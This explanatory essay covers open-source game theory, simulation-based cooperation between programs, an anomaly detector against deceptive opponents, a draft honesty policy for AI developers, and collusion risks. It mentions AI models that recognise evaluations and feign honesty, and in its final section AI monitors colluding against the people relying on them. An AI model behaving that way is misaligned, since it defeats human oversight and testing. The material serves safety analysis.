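Two reasonable-looking programs may still fail to reach mutual cooperation. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove that when "defect unless there is a proof of cooperation" meets "cooperate unless there is a proof of defection", the first always defects and the second always cooperates, however long they search. Running such searches is computationally impractical, so Duclaux and colleagues work out by proof what the programs would do.

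### Running a copy of the other agent

Simulation avoids the need for proofs. A program can run the other program, see what it does, and do the same. But if both do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a fix in which the program cooperates without running the simulation with a small probability *ε*, and otherwise runs it. The chain of simulations then eventually ends in unconditional cooperation, which every program in the chain copies. With *ε* = 0.05, the chain is 20 runs long on average. An opponent that always defects gets 3 one time in twenty and 1 otherwise. Its average is 1.1, well below the 2 it would get by cooperating.

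The method fails in larger groups because the number of runs grows rapidly. With three players, each run starts 2 − 2*ε* new runs on average, or 1.9 here.

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can simulate another. Suppose a recipient can either trust a sender or walk away, in which case both get nothing. If the recipient trusts the sender and the sender keeps its word, each gains 1. If the sender betrays that trust, it gains 2 and the recipient loses 2. Without simulation, the sender would betray, so the recipient walks away. When the recipient can simulate the sender but each simulation takes some effort, a little betrayal can still occur.

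Now suppose the recipient can learn the sender's choice by simulating the sender, which lowers the recipient's own payoff by 0.2. If the recipient always simulated, the sender would always be honest, and the recipient would be losing 0.2 unnecessarily. In equilibrium, the recipient simulates half the time and the sender is honest 90 per cent of the time. The recipient's average payoff is 0.7 and the sender's is 1, so both do better when the recipient can simulate the sender.

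### Is the code shown the code that runs?

All of this assumes that the program a player reveals is the one that acts. Otherwise, a player could reveal a cooperative program and run another that always defects. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other observes, the only stable outcomes are the ones the game would have had without any inspection. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

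One solution is for both players to hand their programs to a neutral host, which shows each program to the other and then runs both. The players must still trust the host not to swap or alter the code, but this may be easier than trusting each other, because a host that serves many players has a reputation to lose, while a player in a single game may not.

Testing a program without reading its code leaves a similar gap if the program can distinguish a test from real use. Duclaux and colleagues note that AI models that recognise evaluations raise this concern. A simulated agent that knows it is in a simulation could likewise pretend to be honest.

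### Noticing that something is wrong

Alon and colleagues built an anomaly detector for agents that can't follow a cleverer opponent's reasoning. It doesn't need access to the opponent's code. It first checks whether the opponent's actions are typical of any kind of opponent known to the agent. For kinds whose behaviour changes over time, it simulates many sequences of actions and measures how much an ordinary file-compression program can shrink them. A real sequence that shrinks much more or much less is suspicious. The detector also checks whether the agent's total earnings are within the expected range. If no known kind of opponent passes both checks, the agent switches to a defensive policy.

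In one of the test games, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit in each of twelve rounds. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The deceptive sender opens with a generous offer, which makes the receiver think that offers are random and that refusing bad ones is pointless, and then offers very little. A receiver with the detector can notice that the low offers are too repetitive and that it has earned too little, and it refuses every offer after that. This threat forced the deceptive sender to make better and more varied offers, and in one setting cut the ratio of its earnings to the receiver's by more than 40 per cent.

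The detector doesn't reveal what the opponent is planning. Under strict settings, it flagged senders that really were random as deceivers, which ended profitable dealings with them. Against one kind of deceiver, some settings cut the receiver's earnings by more than half. Because the detector compares patterns over time, it is also of little use against a sender that makes only one announcement.

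### Honesty policies towards AI systems

In May 2026, Forethought published a draft policy that turns Redwood Research's idea of a reserved string into rules an AI company could adopt. The company would promise not to deceive its AI systems in any statement between two special tags, which only designated administrators could use.

Outside the tags, the company may still run tests with invented scenarios. But if it makes a version of a model that doesn't know about the honesty policy, it may not falsely offer to cooperate with that version. There are exceptions for training text that discusses the tags and for models that must withstand every kind of input. Those models would learn not to rely on the tags.

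A believable policy could let AI developers and AI systems both gain from deals that neither can now rely on. Redwood Research suggests paying AI systems to reveal that their goals differ from their developer's, to show their full abilities in tests, or to help with safety research. In a small precedent, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt offered Anthropic's model Claude a deal to reveal its objections to its training, and the main commitments were kept. However, the prompt contained false statements about how Anthropic trained the model, which Redwood Research thinks a disclaimer should have addressed.

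The main doubt is whether anyone would enforce the policy. No law protects AI systems from fraud. The officer who checks compliance would be appointed under the company's own policy, and the draft contains only a broad intention to compensate deceived systems. A system also can't easily check the tags. It would need outside tools to compare them with a published code, and the company could fake their results.

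Several of the draft's provisions make more sense as ways to raise *d*, the chance that a breach is discovered. The company would log every use of the tags, publish a report each quarter and protect whistleblowers. It would also promise not to remove examples of its own violations from later models' training text. These steps give the company more to lose by cheating on small deals. They do less to deter cheating on a single very valuable offer, and nothing if the company can also falsify the record.

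The policy would have a drawback even if the company kept to it. Researchers learn from experiments in which a model believes it works for a reckless developer or doesn't know it is an AI, and Forethought acknowledges that keeping a model aware of the honesty policy would interfere with some of these.

### Partners and outsiders

Most of these remedies make a promise more reliable for the agent that receives it, whatever the promise is for. In the earlier example, armies A and B tricked C into guarding the wrong site, but B worried that A would use B as a decoy. A binding contract with A, a long partnership, or a chance to read A's program would remove B's worry and make the feint against C easier to carry out.

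Duclaux and colleagues simulated programs playing the prisoner's dilemma and treated mutual cooperation as collusion. As the programs learned more about each other, they could sustain more cooperation, apart from some narrow exceptions when they knew very little. This matters for safety methods in which one AI system is supposed to criticise or monitor another, because the two might cooperate against the people relying on them. Tewolde and colleagues likewise warn that their mechanisms could support collusion.

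Remedies that don't depend on who is listening protect outsiders better. A fine for false statements applies to A's public announcement even if B knew the truth, which is why a certificate of independent pricing can deter a sham bid. A visible commitment also protects C, since an army that has burned its boats on the left bank can't secretly attack on the right. C can run its own checks for anomalies, but only if it deals with A and B often enough to establish a pattern. Reputation protects C only if C later learns that it was deceived and A will need C's trust again.

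Letting agents read each other's programs can help or hinder deception, depending on who has access. If only B can read A's program, B can be sure of its partner while C has no way to check A's announcement. If C can read it too, C will find the instruction to announce one site and attack the other. The designer of a system of AI agents may be able to decide who has access. Hiding the agents' programs from one another would make collusion harder, but it would also deprive honest agents of a way to prove that their announcements are sincere.
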